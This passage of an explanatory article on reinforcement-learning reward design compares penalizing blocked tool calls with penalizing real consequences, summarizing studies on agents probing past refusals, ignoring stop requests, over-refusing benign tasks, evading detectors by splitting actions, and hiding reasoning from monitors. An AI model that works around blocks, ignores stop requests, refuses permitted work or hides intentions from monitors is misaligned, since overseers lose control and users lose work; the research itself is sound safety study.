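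Explaining a refusal makes it more useful to the agent, which can raise the value of trying. For example, if the message states who needs the folder and why, and this cuts the remaining work from six calls to three, the blocked run takes four calls and earns 0.92. This is more than the safe route earns, so trying first gives a higher expected reward at any level of risk.

| Training set-up | Trying first pays if *p* is below |
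|---|---|
| The block stops every harm | 0.83 |
| The same, but calls are free | Makes no difference |
| The block misses 17% and the grader penalizes the misses | 0.37 |
| The block misses 17% and the grader overlooks them too | Pays at any risk |
| The block explains itself and halves the remaining work | Pays at any risk |
| No block, and harm costs 1 | 0.10 |

Developers explain refusals because it helps agents finish their work. According to the coding tool company Cursor, an agent told why its classifier blocked an action can often narrow the action or choose a different tool. Anthropic returns the reason and tells the model to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. It also stops the model after three denials in a row or 20 in total and hands over to the user. A training sandbox that ended the run at that point, without reward, would penalize long series of probes,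 though the first two blocks would still carry little penalty.

Messages meant to help an agent can reveal more than the designer intended. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a model trained in a large collection of environments, reports that 60 of them returned some form of the reference solution to the agent. The leak often came through feedback, or through error text meant to help the agent retry. In one environment, every failed submission returned the name and result of each hidden test. The developers limited the feedback to correctness, scores and counts.

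### Environments that score outcomes

Some environments use consequence scoring on purpose. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes one for agents that defend a company against a cyberattack. A simulated attacker, itself a language model, moves through fixed stages from a phishing email to stealing data. The agent reads logs, alerts and emails, and it can contain the attack by isolating a computer, blocking a web domain or resetting an account. It earns 1 for each correct containment action, loses 0.5 for each wrong one, up to a cap, and loses 0.1 for every step. This part of the score excludes the agent's written report and counts only executed actions that change the state of the simulated world.

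Under this rule, an agent that tried to isolate the wrong server but failed, for example because it got the arguments wrong, would lose 0.1 for the step and nothing for choosing the wrong server. The rest of the reward depends less on outcomes. The agent loses 2 if it reads text planted by the attacker and then executes a tool call containing some of that text, whatever the call achieves.

*OpenSec* does not block wrong containment actions, so they reduce the reward, but only slightly. By the numbers above, an action is worth taking if it has more than a 40% chance of being right, and a 10% chance is enough once the agent has reached the cap on penalties. Barnes tested four models that had not trained in the environment, on 40 episodes each. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 90–97% of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72% and waited longer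 before acting, and it got the lowest average reward of the four. Barnes points out that a model can score highly by trying nearly everything. A consequence penalty that is too small therefore has much the same effect as one that never applies. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this reward. It still took a wrong action in 70% of episodes and correctly contained only 47.5% of the targets.

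Thinking Machines' *Agent RL*, a published recipe for training tool-using agents, scores the state of the sandbox. The tasks involve editing documents, working with spreadsheets and drafting emails. The program records the sandbox's files before and after the run and lists those the agent created, modified or deleted. A language-model judge checks this list and the agent's final answer against a rubric, usually of three to eight criteria. The reward is the share of criteria met.

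Like any comparison of files, this one misses blocked deletions, files that the agent only read, and files that it changed and then restored. Executed harm can also escape the penalty, because the judge scores only what the rubric covers. If no criterion requires the backup to survive, the agent can delete it without penalty. The reward doesn't penalize calls either, so the recipe is a real example of the free-calls variant, up to a limit of 50 turns.

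*Evo-Bench* (2026) explicitly states that only real consequences are penalized. In this benchmark, one model improves the software around another and could cheat by searching the web for the benchmark's answers. The check applies to the information the model receives, so a failed request carries no penalty, and a request that the safeguard blocks in time does not count as a violation. A separate audit looks for searches aimed at the benchmark itself and for attempts to hide them, so the developers evidently did not think checking outcomes was enough.

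Another option is to exclude bad runs from training. When *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model for command-line work, attempts a blocked operation during training, it receives an explanation and carries on. The developers exclude runs in which they confirm cheating. This avoids reinforcing the cheating, but unlike a penalty, it doesn't train the agent against it.

Outcome scoring can also fail when nothing blocks the action, if breaking a rule makes no difference to the result. *RLVP* (2026) gives the example of calling a customer outside business hours, which doesn't affect whether a billing dispute gets resolved. In its experiments, agents trained only on outcomes solved their tasks and broke such rules in nearly every episode. This is direct evidence that training on outcomes doesn't remove the habit of breaking them.

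### The case for scoring outcomes

One advantage of outcome scoring is that comparing files gives the same result every time. Another is that, unlike an attempt penalty, it doesn't require anyone to judge from the text of a command whether it would have done harm.

Outcome scoring also spares harmless exploration. Agents often learn about a restriction only by running into it. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve coding agents a standard set of 89 ordinary tasks, such as installing a tool or compiling a program. The agents worked under restrictions like those in company networks but weren't told about them. Under the strictest policy, a third of the trials with complete records (675 of 2,051) contained at least one blocked action. Penalizing every blocked call would therefore penalize much of this ordinary work.

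False alarms also do little harm under a consequence penalty. Anthropic makes this point about its own classifier, where a mistaken block only makes the agent retry once. In the disk-space example, that retry would reduce the agent's reward by 0.02, too little to deter it from useful deletions.

These advantages all depend on harmful actions having effects the grader can detect. Outcome scoring works well in a throwaway copy, where a bad deletion goes through and the grader can find the missing file. When a reliable block stops such calls, the agent's only evidence about which ones would have done damage is an error message that carries almost no penalty.

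### What current agents do after a refusal

If training does reward probing, agents should persist after a refusal. Many do persist, though often for other reasons.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) counted what agents did after a tool call was denied. Their program checks every tool call against a formally written policy before the call runs. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks in areas such as retail and air travel. In one condition, the agent was told only that the call had not run. In the other, it was also given the rule it had broken and a hint.

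| | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran with the requirement met | 34 | 48 |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |

Feedback reduced the repetition from about 1.6 blocked calls per action to 1.4. This is consistent with the calculation in which explained refusals encourage probing, because the guard was new to these models and they had no chance to learn over many episodes that its explanations save work.

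Some of the persistence was legitimate. An agent might try to exchange an order, learn that the customer hasn't confirmed, ask the customer and send the call again. That agent has met a missing requirement, whereas one that is probing sends another doubtful call just to see whether it passes. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials by what would have fixed them. In 298 cases the agent had skipped an earlier step, such as authenticating the customer, and in 185 it lacked the customer's approval. Another 252 calls needed different arguments, and 534 needed a different tool. The remaining 344 had no fix, because the action was already done or the policy ruled it out. About four denials in five therefore left a legitimate way forward, so a raw count of calls after a denial is a poor measure of probing without a log of what the agent did in between.

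Exact repetition is also poor evidence of probing because an agent usually learns nothing new from a second identical call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, repeated failed calls mainly because they copied text already in the transcript. Gumaan compared how likely each model was to write a call before it failed and after the failure appeared in the transcript. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and most of the increase remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. The smallest model that Sankar and colleagues tested fits this pattern, since it repeated denied calls just as often with feedback as without. Much larger models may behave differently.

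In the test by Davidovich and colleagues, which used stronger and more recent agents, the restrictions barely increased how often agents gave up. On tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that stopped early rose from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Trials that hit the network block averaged 10.5 network denials, and the comparable figure for denied privileges was 1.4. When the team read 200 runs of two tasks in detail, they found that nearly all the overhead came from agents building an alternative to the blocked path. Nobody had told the agents not to do this, and the policy allowed the alternatives, so most of it was ordinary problem-solving. Still, the results show that a denial alone rarely makes a coding agent stop and ask.

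When a refusal marks a clear boundary, current agents seem more restrained. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested three commercial coding agents on boundaries such as a refused web address and a destructive shortcut. A gate blocked and logged every forbidden request. The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and all five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents' training methods are mostly secret, so the results can't show whether penalties explain OpenCode's persistence or the other two agents' restraint.

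An agent that has learned to treat a refusal only as information about what works would have no reason to obey a notice that doesn't block it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested how agents respond to such notices. The agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a message asking automated agents to disconnect. They had valid credentials and could carry on. In 20 trials each, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, GPT-4o withdrew in 75% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. A fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, rarely got far enough to see the notice. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials when its instructions said the owner had authorized the check, which was arguably the right response.

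Requests to stop worked less well when they came in the middle of a task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini obeyed none of the 40 requests and ran two or three more commands, on average, before finishing. They always acknowledged the request when it appeared as a message in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it appeared in the output of a command. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same set-up, although it had been the least compliant of the four models at the start of a task. Munirathinam also tested a program that ends the run as soon as the request appears, and it worked as designed in all 120 trials. These are small samples of older models, and the differences between the models could come from any part of their training.

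One agent, Search-R1, does behave in line with its reward. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave six agents a search tool that refused when its documents did not answer the question. For three of them, the refusal raised the rate of admitting ignorance from 24.4% to 83.7%. Search-R1 was never rewarded in training for answering "unknown" and, as one would expect, it admitted ignorance in under 1% of episodes and answered wrongly in 94%. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also ignored nearly all the refusals, and nobody trained a second Search-R1 with a different reward for comparison.

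## Penalizing the attempt itself

An attempt penalty lowers the agent's reward when the sandbox blocks a harmful action. William Saunders and colleagues used one to train agents on Atari games in 2017. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty and decide what counts as an attempt, which is harder.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the grader subtracts *P* for each blocked deletion. In the disk-space example, trying first still earns 0.98 if the folder held nothing important, but a blocked run now earns 0.86 − *P*. The expected reward for trying first is

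0.98 × (1 − *p*) + (0.86 − *P*) × *p* = 0.98 − (0.12 + *P*) × *p*

The safe route earns 0.88, so trying first pays only when *p* is below

0.10 ÷ (0.12 + *P*)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0.83, as before. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.10 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.16. A penalty of 0.88 raises the denominator to 1 and lowers the threshold to 0.10, which is what the agent would learn if its harmful actions were executed.

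A penalty of 0.88 for a blocked attempt has the same effect as a harm penalty of 1 because a blocked agent still has to make the safe route's six calls, which lower its score by 0.12. An agent that destroys the backup has already freed the space and doesn't need those calls. With these penalties, a blocked run and a run that destroys the backup in a throwaway copy both score −0.02. Penalizing blocked attempts by 1 instead would give a slightly more cautious threshold of 0.09. A threshold of 0.01 would take a penalty of 9.88. No finite penalty brings the threshold down to zero, as Alshiekh and colleagues pointed out for shields.

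The penalty also changes whether the agent should ask the user first. Suppose asking takes one call and the user knows what is in the folder. Asking and then deleting earns 0.96, and asking and then taking the safe route earns 0.86. Without an attempt penalty, asking never earns more than trying, because trying reveals the same information and saves a call. With a penalty of 0.88, asking earns more once *p* exceeds about 0.02.

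Standard GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. If the runs in a group differ only in whether they tried the deletion, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards keeps the threshold at 0.5 for every penalty, including zero. A larger penalty helps only if the groups contain other differences in reward or the designer leaves out the division.

### Three kinds of request at Ant Group

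Sha and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, built a reward that depends on the calls an agent issues. They had a DeepSeek model generate 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool replies. Some requests are benign, such as asking for the weather. Others are malicious, such as asking the agent to extract every cloud credential and email them to the user. The rest are sensitive, meaning the request is innocent but involves a risky action, such as removing the temporary files in a cache folder.

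| Request | The agent earns the reward if it | It earns nothing if it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Makes a well-formed tool call without asking for confirmation | Makes no valid call, or asks first |
| Malicious | Clearly refuses and writes no tool-call tag | Writes a tool-call tag, or doesn't refuse |
| Sensitive | Asks the user, then follows the answer | Acts without asking, or acts against the answer |

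A separate check multiplies this reward by zero if the output doesn't end properly or leaves a reasoning tag unmatched.

The "penalty" for a malicious call is therefore only a withheld reward. In a policy-gradient method, this can have the same effect as subtracting reward, because a run that earns zero falls below the average if other runs earn something. Sha and colleagues normalize rewards over the whole batch, so a zero can count against the agent even if it called a tool in every run of that request.

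The model could still try to invoke tools without the tag, and these attempts satisfied the tag rule just as refusals did, so the reward also depends on the refusal classifier. The tag rule is still necessary because models sometimes refuse in words and make the call anyway.

For sensitive requests, the environment simulates the user's answer by choosing yes or no at random. The agent can't predict the answer from the request, so it has to ask and then read the reply. Because a random yes doesn't indicate whether the action is harmless, the agent learns to obey the user without learning which deletions do damage. In the disk-space example, an agent whose request fell into the sensitive class would earn nothing for deleting an empty folder without asking, so the risk *p* would no longer be part of the calculation.

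Sha and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, first against malicious and sensitive user requests only, and then against malicious tools as well. The first two columns below measure resistance to such requests on the public benchmark Agent-SafetyBench and on the researchers' own test set. InjecAgent measures how often instructions planted in a tool's reply succeed, so lower is better. The last two columns measure ordinary tool use on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and its "Live" version.

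| Model and training | Agent-SafetyBench | Own malicious requests | InjecAgent (lower is better) | BFCL | BFCL-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 15.3 | 0.9 | 36.8 | 95.3 | 75.2 |
| 7B, user threats | 69.9 | 99.2 | 26.7 | 84.3 | 54.7 |
| 7B, user and tool threats | 50.1 | 99.9 | 28.3 | 91.3 | 54.7 |
| 14B, before training | 31.9 | 5.6 | 12.4 | 95.5 | 74.8 |
| 14B, user threats | 88.8 | 97.3 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 32.2 |
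| 14B, user and tool threats | 43.5 | 99.2 | 3.0 | 67.3 | 42.2 |

The near-perfect scores on malicious requests were measured on data much like the training data, so Agent-SafetyBench is a better test. The gains there are large but uneven. The 14B model trained on user threats also became far more likely to obey instructions planted in tool replies. Training on tool threats fixed that, but the model's Agent-SafetyBench score fell by half.

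The 14B model's BFCL-Live score fell from 74.8 to 32.2, which is hard to reconcile with Sha and colleagues' description of the loss of general ability as small. The same model improved from 75.0 to 92.5 on their own utility test, so it had not stopped using tools. The scores don't show how much of the loss comes from needless refusals and how much from ordinary mistakes.

*RUBAS* retests a slightly adapted version of this reward on other models. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the average risk score over four benchmarks from 52.7 to 24.2, while the BFCL score fell only from 83.7 to 80.8. Qwen3-14B gave a similar result. After training, however, GLM-4.7-Flash produced repetitive text or failed to issue calls, and it scored zero on BFCL. Two further training seeds failed in the same way. Of the 2,353 training requests, 2,000 were harmful, and any tool call on those forfeited the reward, so a model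 could do well by not calling tools. The mix of requests can't be the whole explanation, because training on the same requests with the more detailed *RUBAS* reward left the model's tool use intact.

*RUBAS* reports an ablation that removed the scale for grading tool use from the reward and kept the other three. Qwen3-8B's safety score fell by 5.7 points, and its BFCL score hardly changed. The paper also describes a case similar to the disk-space example, in which the models received a vague request to clear unnecessary files. Most of the models trained by other methods deleted files, while the one trained with *RUBAS* asked for confirmation.

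### Grading each call

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation doesn't reliably stop it from carrying them out through tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests as plain chat and in two versions with tools. Models that refused in chat often made the harmful call when they had a tool, and model size didn't predict the gap between the two behaviors. This is a reason to grade the tool calls themselves.

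*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the attempt itself in agents that search before they answer a question. A language-model judge labels each search query as safe or unsafe. A safe query adds 1 to the reward and an unsafe one subtracts 3.5, both multiplied by a small weight, and later queries count slightly less. The reward arrives at the token that closes the query. Most of the experiments use PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that can use this timing to attribute the reward to that query, whereas standard GRPO would spread the same penalty over the whole run.

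The table gives the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of harmful requests, the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark and StrongREJECT.

| Agent | Redteaming Resistance | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to answer questions correctly | 32.4% | 36.3% |
| The same, with unsafe queries blocked in use | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| Also trained on the safety and helpfulness of answers | 8.9% | 5.8% |
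| The same, with the reward for each query added | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Blocking the queries did little to reduce harm, since the model could still write a harmful answer without them. Adding the query reward cut the remaining harm by three quarters or more. On the first set, it also reduced the share of requests for which the agent searched from 41.9% to 21.8%.

These figures count harmful answers, so they only indirectly show how the penalty affected the queries. The term also rewards safe searches, so it isn't purely a penalty. It helped only when combined with a reward for helpfulness. When Zhan and colleagues removed that reward, the agent mostly refused, and adding the query term made harm slightly rarer on the first set and slightly more common on the second. This fits the disk-space example, where the attempt penalty matters because the task reward favors trying.

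A designer can also penalize the order of the calls without judging whether any of them is harmful. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. One rule might be that every search must eventually lead to a citation. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

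This score makes up half the reward, and the rest depends on the answer and on how closely the run resembles a reference run. A small Qwen model trained this way gained 17.5 percentage points in compliance and 38 in accuracy on patterns absent from its training. The gains extended to tools with unfamiliar names, which suggests the model learned some of the procedure and not just which names to write.

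These were arithmetic exercises with invented tools, but a rule requiring a backup check before any deletion would fit the same format. It would penalize an agent that skipped the check even if the folder it deleted was empty, and nobody would have to know what was in the folder.

### Learning what the detector misses

An attempt penalty teaches the agent to avoid whatever the detector recognizes, which may be narrower than what the designer wants to prevent. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counts prohibited calls in an environment that blocks them, and violations in one that lets them through. In one condition, Llama 3.1 issued prohibited calls in 82 of 100 trials. In an example with a limit of $1,000 per transaction, an agent without tools refused to transfer $2,000. With tools, it tried to send the full amount when the environment blocked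 violations, and sent $1,000 twice when the environment allowed them. Nobody had penalized this agent for attempts, but a penalty based on checking each transfer separately would give it a reason to prefer splitting the transfer.

Anthropic appears to have worried about the same effect. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment. During evaluations, the classifier blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitoring. Anthropic doesn't explain the modification. If ending the task also means the agent loses its reward, an unmodified version would penalize the attempt.

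Misses do less damage than one might expect if they are random. If the block and the grader share a detector that misses a share *m* of harmful deletions, and a missed deletion earns the full 0.98, the threshold becomes

0.10 ÷ ((0.12 + *P*) × (1 − *m*))

With a penalty of 0.88 and the 17% miss rate of Anthropic's product classifier, this value is 0.12. Without the penalty, the same detector made trying first worthwhile at any level of risk. But if the detector always overlooks a certain kind of deletion, *m* is 1 for those deletions and the penalty has no effect, however large.

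One reply is to make the detector look at what a call does. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge the real effect of an action, so if an agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. The company also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, because they might lead it to a bad decision. That precaution would matter more in training, where the reward would reinforce any explanation that got a bad action approved.

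Detectors can also improve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the safety company Apollo Research planted attacks in coding sessions and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. But Apollo's attacks didn't adapt to the classifier over thousands of updates, as an agent in training can. A designer could keep a second detector out of the reward and use it to check whether harmful calls have disappeared or only taken forms that the first detector misses.

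Human reviewers may not be an improvement. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Professional log labelers would presumably do better than people trying to finish a task, but the study didn't test that.

### False alarms and refusals

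A false alarm wastes one of the agent's calls under either a consequence penalty or an attempt penalty. The attempt penalty also deducts *P*, which the agent can avoid by doing less.

Anthropic's two-stage classifier gives realistic false-alarm rates. The full pipeline blocks 0.4% of harmless calls. Its fast first stage flags 8.5% of them but misses 6.6% of harmful actions, compared with 17% for the full pipeline. Suppose a grader checks every call in a long, harmless task. The agent gets a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.02 for each call and 0.88 for each false alarm. Without false alarms, the task is worth doing if it takes fewer than 50 calls. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the average loss per call rises to 0.0235 and the limit falls to about 42 calls. At 8.5%, the average loss is 0.095, and the agent gets more reward by declining any task that takes over ten calls.

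The problem also affects shorter tasks. If the detector checks only deletions in the disk-space example, the 8.5% rate means the agent would delete without checking only when the probability that the folder is needed is below about 0.016, instead of 0.10. The agent would make six calls to investigate a folder that is 98% certain to be disposable.

The designer can reduce these drawbacks by exempting calls that cannot change anything, as Anthropic's product does for file reads and searches. The grader should also be given the user's request. When Anthropic tried a classifier that was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

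Another remedy is to reward useful calls as well as penalize harmful ones. Sha and colleagues withhold the reward if the agent answers a benign request without a tool. *RUBAS* scores helpfulness on a separate scale, and removing that scale lowered Qwen3-8B's BFCL score by 2.1 points while slightly improving its safety score.

Over-refusal doesn't always increase. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three models with MOSAIC, which rewards the safer and more appropriate of two runs. The agent can pause to write a safety check before it acts, and it has a tool for refusing. The table shows refusal rates on AgentHarm, which pairs each malicious task with a benign one.

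| Model | Refuses malicious tasks, before → after | Refuses benign tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |

Phi-4 refused far too often before training. Training brought it closer to the other models but made it somewhat less safe. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained three points on malicious tasks and lost ten on benign ones, which is worse overall unless the malicious tasks are much more serious. Both models were trained with the same reward, so the starting model seems to matter as much as the penalty.

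### Mistakes and permission checks

An agent may issue a harmful call without knowing that it is harmful. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the main reasons for dangerous actions, as when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. Deleting the backup in the disk-space example is such a mistake. Penalizing it discourages the agent from acting without checking, even though the penalty could seem unfair. This is useful in cases like one from Anthropic's log, where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent didn't know whose job it was, and it could have asked.

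The penalty is less useful when checking doesn't help. At a risk of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.88, an agent that investigates carefully but overlooks one backup in twenty still loses about 0.004 reward per run on average, which is too little to discourage checking. If no check could reveal the backup, the agent can only learn to leave such folders alone or to ask someone.

A gentler design would warn the agent the first time and penalize it only if it repeats the call. Elkoussy and Perez tested the warning without the penalty on seven models. Their system blocked a call that broke a rule and issued a warning, but let the call through if the agent sent it again with the same arguments. Compliance improved for five of the models, and they rarely repeated a blocked call. As a training rule, this design would have the same drawback as penalizing only repeated refusals, because the first attempt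 would go unpenalized.

Careful behavior can also resemble an attempt. Many command-line programs have a dry-run option, which lists the files a deletion would remove without removing them. A detector that searches for the deletion command would flag the dry run too. In an example from Sha and colleagues, the agent asks for approval by writing the name of the deletion function between confirmation tags. A crude filter would count the name as an attempt. Their reward doesn't count it, because the agent has a separate format for questions.

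Even with a separate format, the designer must decide how often the agent should ask. If the penalty for asking is near zero and the penalty for attempts is large, the agent will ask about almost everything, and the answers will become less reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In its study, testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The simulated user in the earlier calculation always knew the answer, so a designer who expects users like those testers should penalize questions more, or build a simulated user who sometimes approves the wrong thing.

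### How early a penalty can attach

The grader could penalize the harmful call, the steps that prepare for it, or the reasoning in which the agent decides to make it. Criminal law similarly distinguishes preparation from attempt. Penalizing an earlier stage gives more guidance but relies on weaker evidence that the agent was going to do harm.

Some preparation is objectionable in itself. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The classifier blocks this before the agent uses a token, because the user never authorized the search. By contrast, Anthropic's product lets an agent write a deletion script inside the project folder and checks its contents when the agent tries to run it. Until then, the script may be a draft or something the user wanted to read.

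Agarwal and colleagues use a judge that compares complete runs of the same task in pairs. Each run's main reward is the number of comparisons it wins, with half a point for a tie. The judge ranks an agent that refuses at once above one that follows a planted instruction, opens a sensitive page and then stops. A score based on the final outcome might rate the two equally, since neither did the final harm. The comparison therefore penalizes preparation without a fixed list of forbidden steps, but it requires a judge that can tell suspicious preparation from ordinary work. An agent that stops late still did better than one that never stopped.

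A penalty can even apply before the agent has written the call. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) describes such a penalty for search agents. The method first compares a model's internal activity on harmful and benign queries to find a direction that separates them. During training, it feeds the text up to the opening search tag into a frozen copy of the original model, and subtracts reward if the copy's activity points in the harmful direction. Training used only benign questions, yet it restored the original model's level of safety and kept the accuracy gains. Since the frozen copy receives only the text before the query, the method in effect penalizes the agent's reasoning, and the agent can lower the penalty by changing that reasoning or by not searching.

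Penalizing a model for stating bad intentions is risky, because work published in 2025 found that this can teach the model to hide them and carry on. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train on its models' reasoning. In spring 2026 it found that a fraction of its runs had done so by accident, and it changed its training software to make this less likely.

An ordinary attempt penalty also affects the reasoning somewhat, because GRPO makes both the penalized deletion call and the thoughts that led to it less likely. But if the grader sees only the call, an agent that makes the same call gains nothing by wording its thoughts more innocently. A grader that reads the reasoning gives the agent an incentive to do this. The judge used by Agarwal and colleagues may read the reasoning, since their definition of a complete run includes the agent's plans and safety checks.

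Even a reward aimed at behavior can lead a model to stop showing its reasoning. *RUBAS* subtracts 0.6 if the reasoning in the agent's final response is empty, because a model might otherwise omit it as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria. This penalty encourages the model to write some reasoning but can't make that reasoning honest. Anthropic's product classifier evaluates the action without using the reasoning, which leaves the reasoning available to a separate monitor, where it might reveal bad intentions behind calls that look harmless.

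## Experiments that removed the block after training

The calculations so far predict that an agent trained behind a block will take more risks once the block is removed, and that penalizing attempts will reduce this effect. Researchers have tested versions of both predictions, mostly before 2025 and mostly on small neural networks that learned a game or a simulated control task from scratch. In some experiments they removed the block after training, and in others they left it in place and counted how often the agent attempted an action that the block stopped.

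### Two-player Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a map of corridors and picks a direction at every crossing. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own color first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie.

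At each crossing, the shield uses a model of the opponent to estimate how likely each direction is to end in a collision within the next 15 steps, assuming the snake plays as safely as possible afterwards. It removes every direction whose risk exceeds a threshold, and the agent chooses from the rest. If every direction is too risky, the shield leaves only the safest.

The agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The rewards were 10 for each apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a defeat and −50 for a tie. Könighofer and colleagues chose them to encourage the dangerous tactic of cutting off the opponent. Training lasted 270,000 steps under four conditions. One agent had no shield, and another had a shield with a risk threshold of 1%. The other two had "informed" shields, with thresholds of 1% and 50%, which also gave the agent −100 for each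 blocked direction.

Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 184 |

The four agents performed similarly with the shield on, but without it, the agent that had crashed in training and lost reward for it won far more often than the agent that had never been allowed to crash. The penalties closed only part of the gap between them.

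Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, because a snake also loses if the opponent finishes its apples first. With the 1% shield on, these agents lost only in that way. The last column is therefore a rough guide to how many wins each agent lost to collisions, though a snake without the shield can also take shortcuts to apples and win games it would otherwise have lost. Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions directly in 1,000 unshielded games after every 10,000 training steps. They found that the agent trained without a shield learned to avoid collisions better than the others.

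Luck in the games can't explain the gap between 870 and 698 wins, the main result, because a count of around 750 wins in 1,000 games typically varies by about 14. Luck could explain the gap between the two informed agents. A second agent, which earned more for apples and nothing for cutting off its opponent, also collided less often if it had trained without a shield. Among its shielded versions, the informed shield with the 1% threshold clearly reduced collisions, while the one with the 50% threshold did no better than a shield without penalties.

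The informed shield penalized every blocked direction at a crossing, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. This gave the Snake agents more information about danger than an attempt penalty would have, but they still learned less than the agent that crashed.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too long before the harm. A crash penalty applies to the move that immediately causes the crash, while the shield penalizes moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, and it may be harder for the network to learn what those moves have in common. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from other possible explanations. The shield gave the same −100 to a direction with a 2% risk as to one that was certain to be fatal, so the agent couldn't learn from the penalty which risks were worst. The shielded agents also spent less time in dangerous positions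 and had less practice at escaping from them.

### A drone without its safety filter

The Snake study always used a penalty of 100, but Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the penalty's size in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure eight in five seconds. It could earn up to 1 point at each of 250 steps by staying close to the path. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave the area. A safety filter changed each unsafe motor command as little as possible.

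Some agents trained with the filter and received an attempt penalty proportional to the square of each correction, so more severe attempts lost more reward. Others trained without the filter and received a consequence penalty, a fixed amount for each step on which they broke a limit. The scores below measure how well the drone followed the path, excluding all penalties, and each row averages five training runs.

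| Training | Penalty weight | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, violations penalized | 0 | 200 | 222 |
| | 0.01 | 208 | 229 |
| | 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| | 1 | 199 | 207 |
| Filter, corrections penalized | 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| | 1 | 214 | 31 |
| | 10 | 211 | 211 |
| | 100 | 202 | 202 |

The agent trained with a penalty weight of 1 had the best score with the filter on but could barely fly the course without it. A developer who tuned the penalty using filtered scores would have picked this agent. Raising the weight to 10 lowered the score by 3 points with the filter and raised it by 180 without it, although results at that weight varied widely.

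Action aliasing helps explain the collapse, since a light penalty does little to counter the aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including some on real quadrotors, in which penalties that grew with the size of the correction often worked better than constant penalties or none.

The drone could score well and still be unsafe. Without the filter, every agent broke the limits, including those with the heaviest penalties, though larger penalties of either kind reduced the number of violations. The agents that trained without the filter didn't learn to comply either, even though their violations had real consequences, because the reward for following the path was too high. They broke a limit on 67–83% of training steps, and they failed to learn the task at all when the penalty for a violation was above 1.

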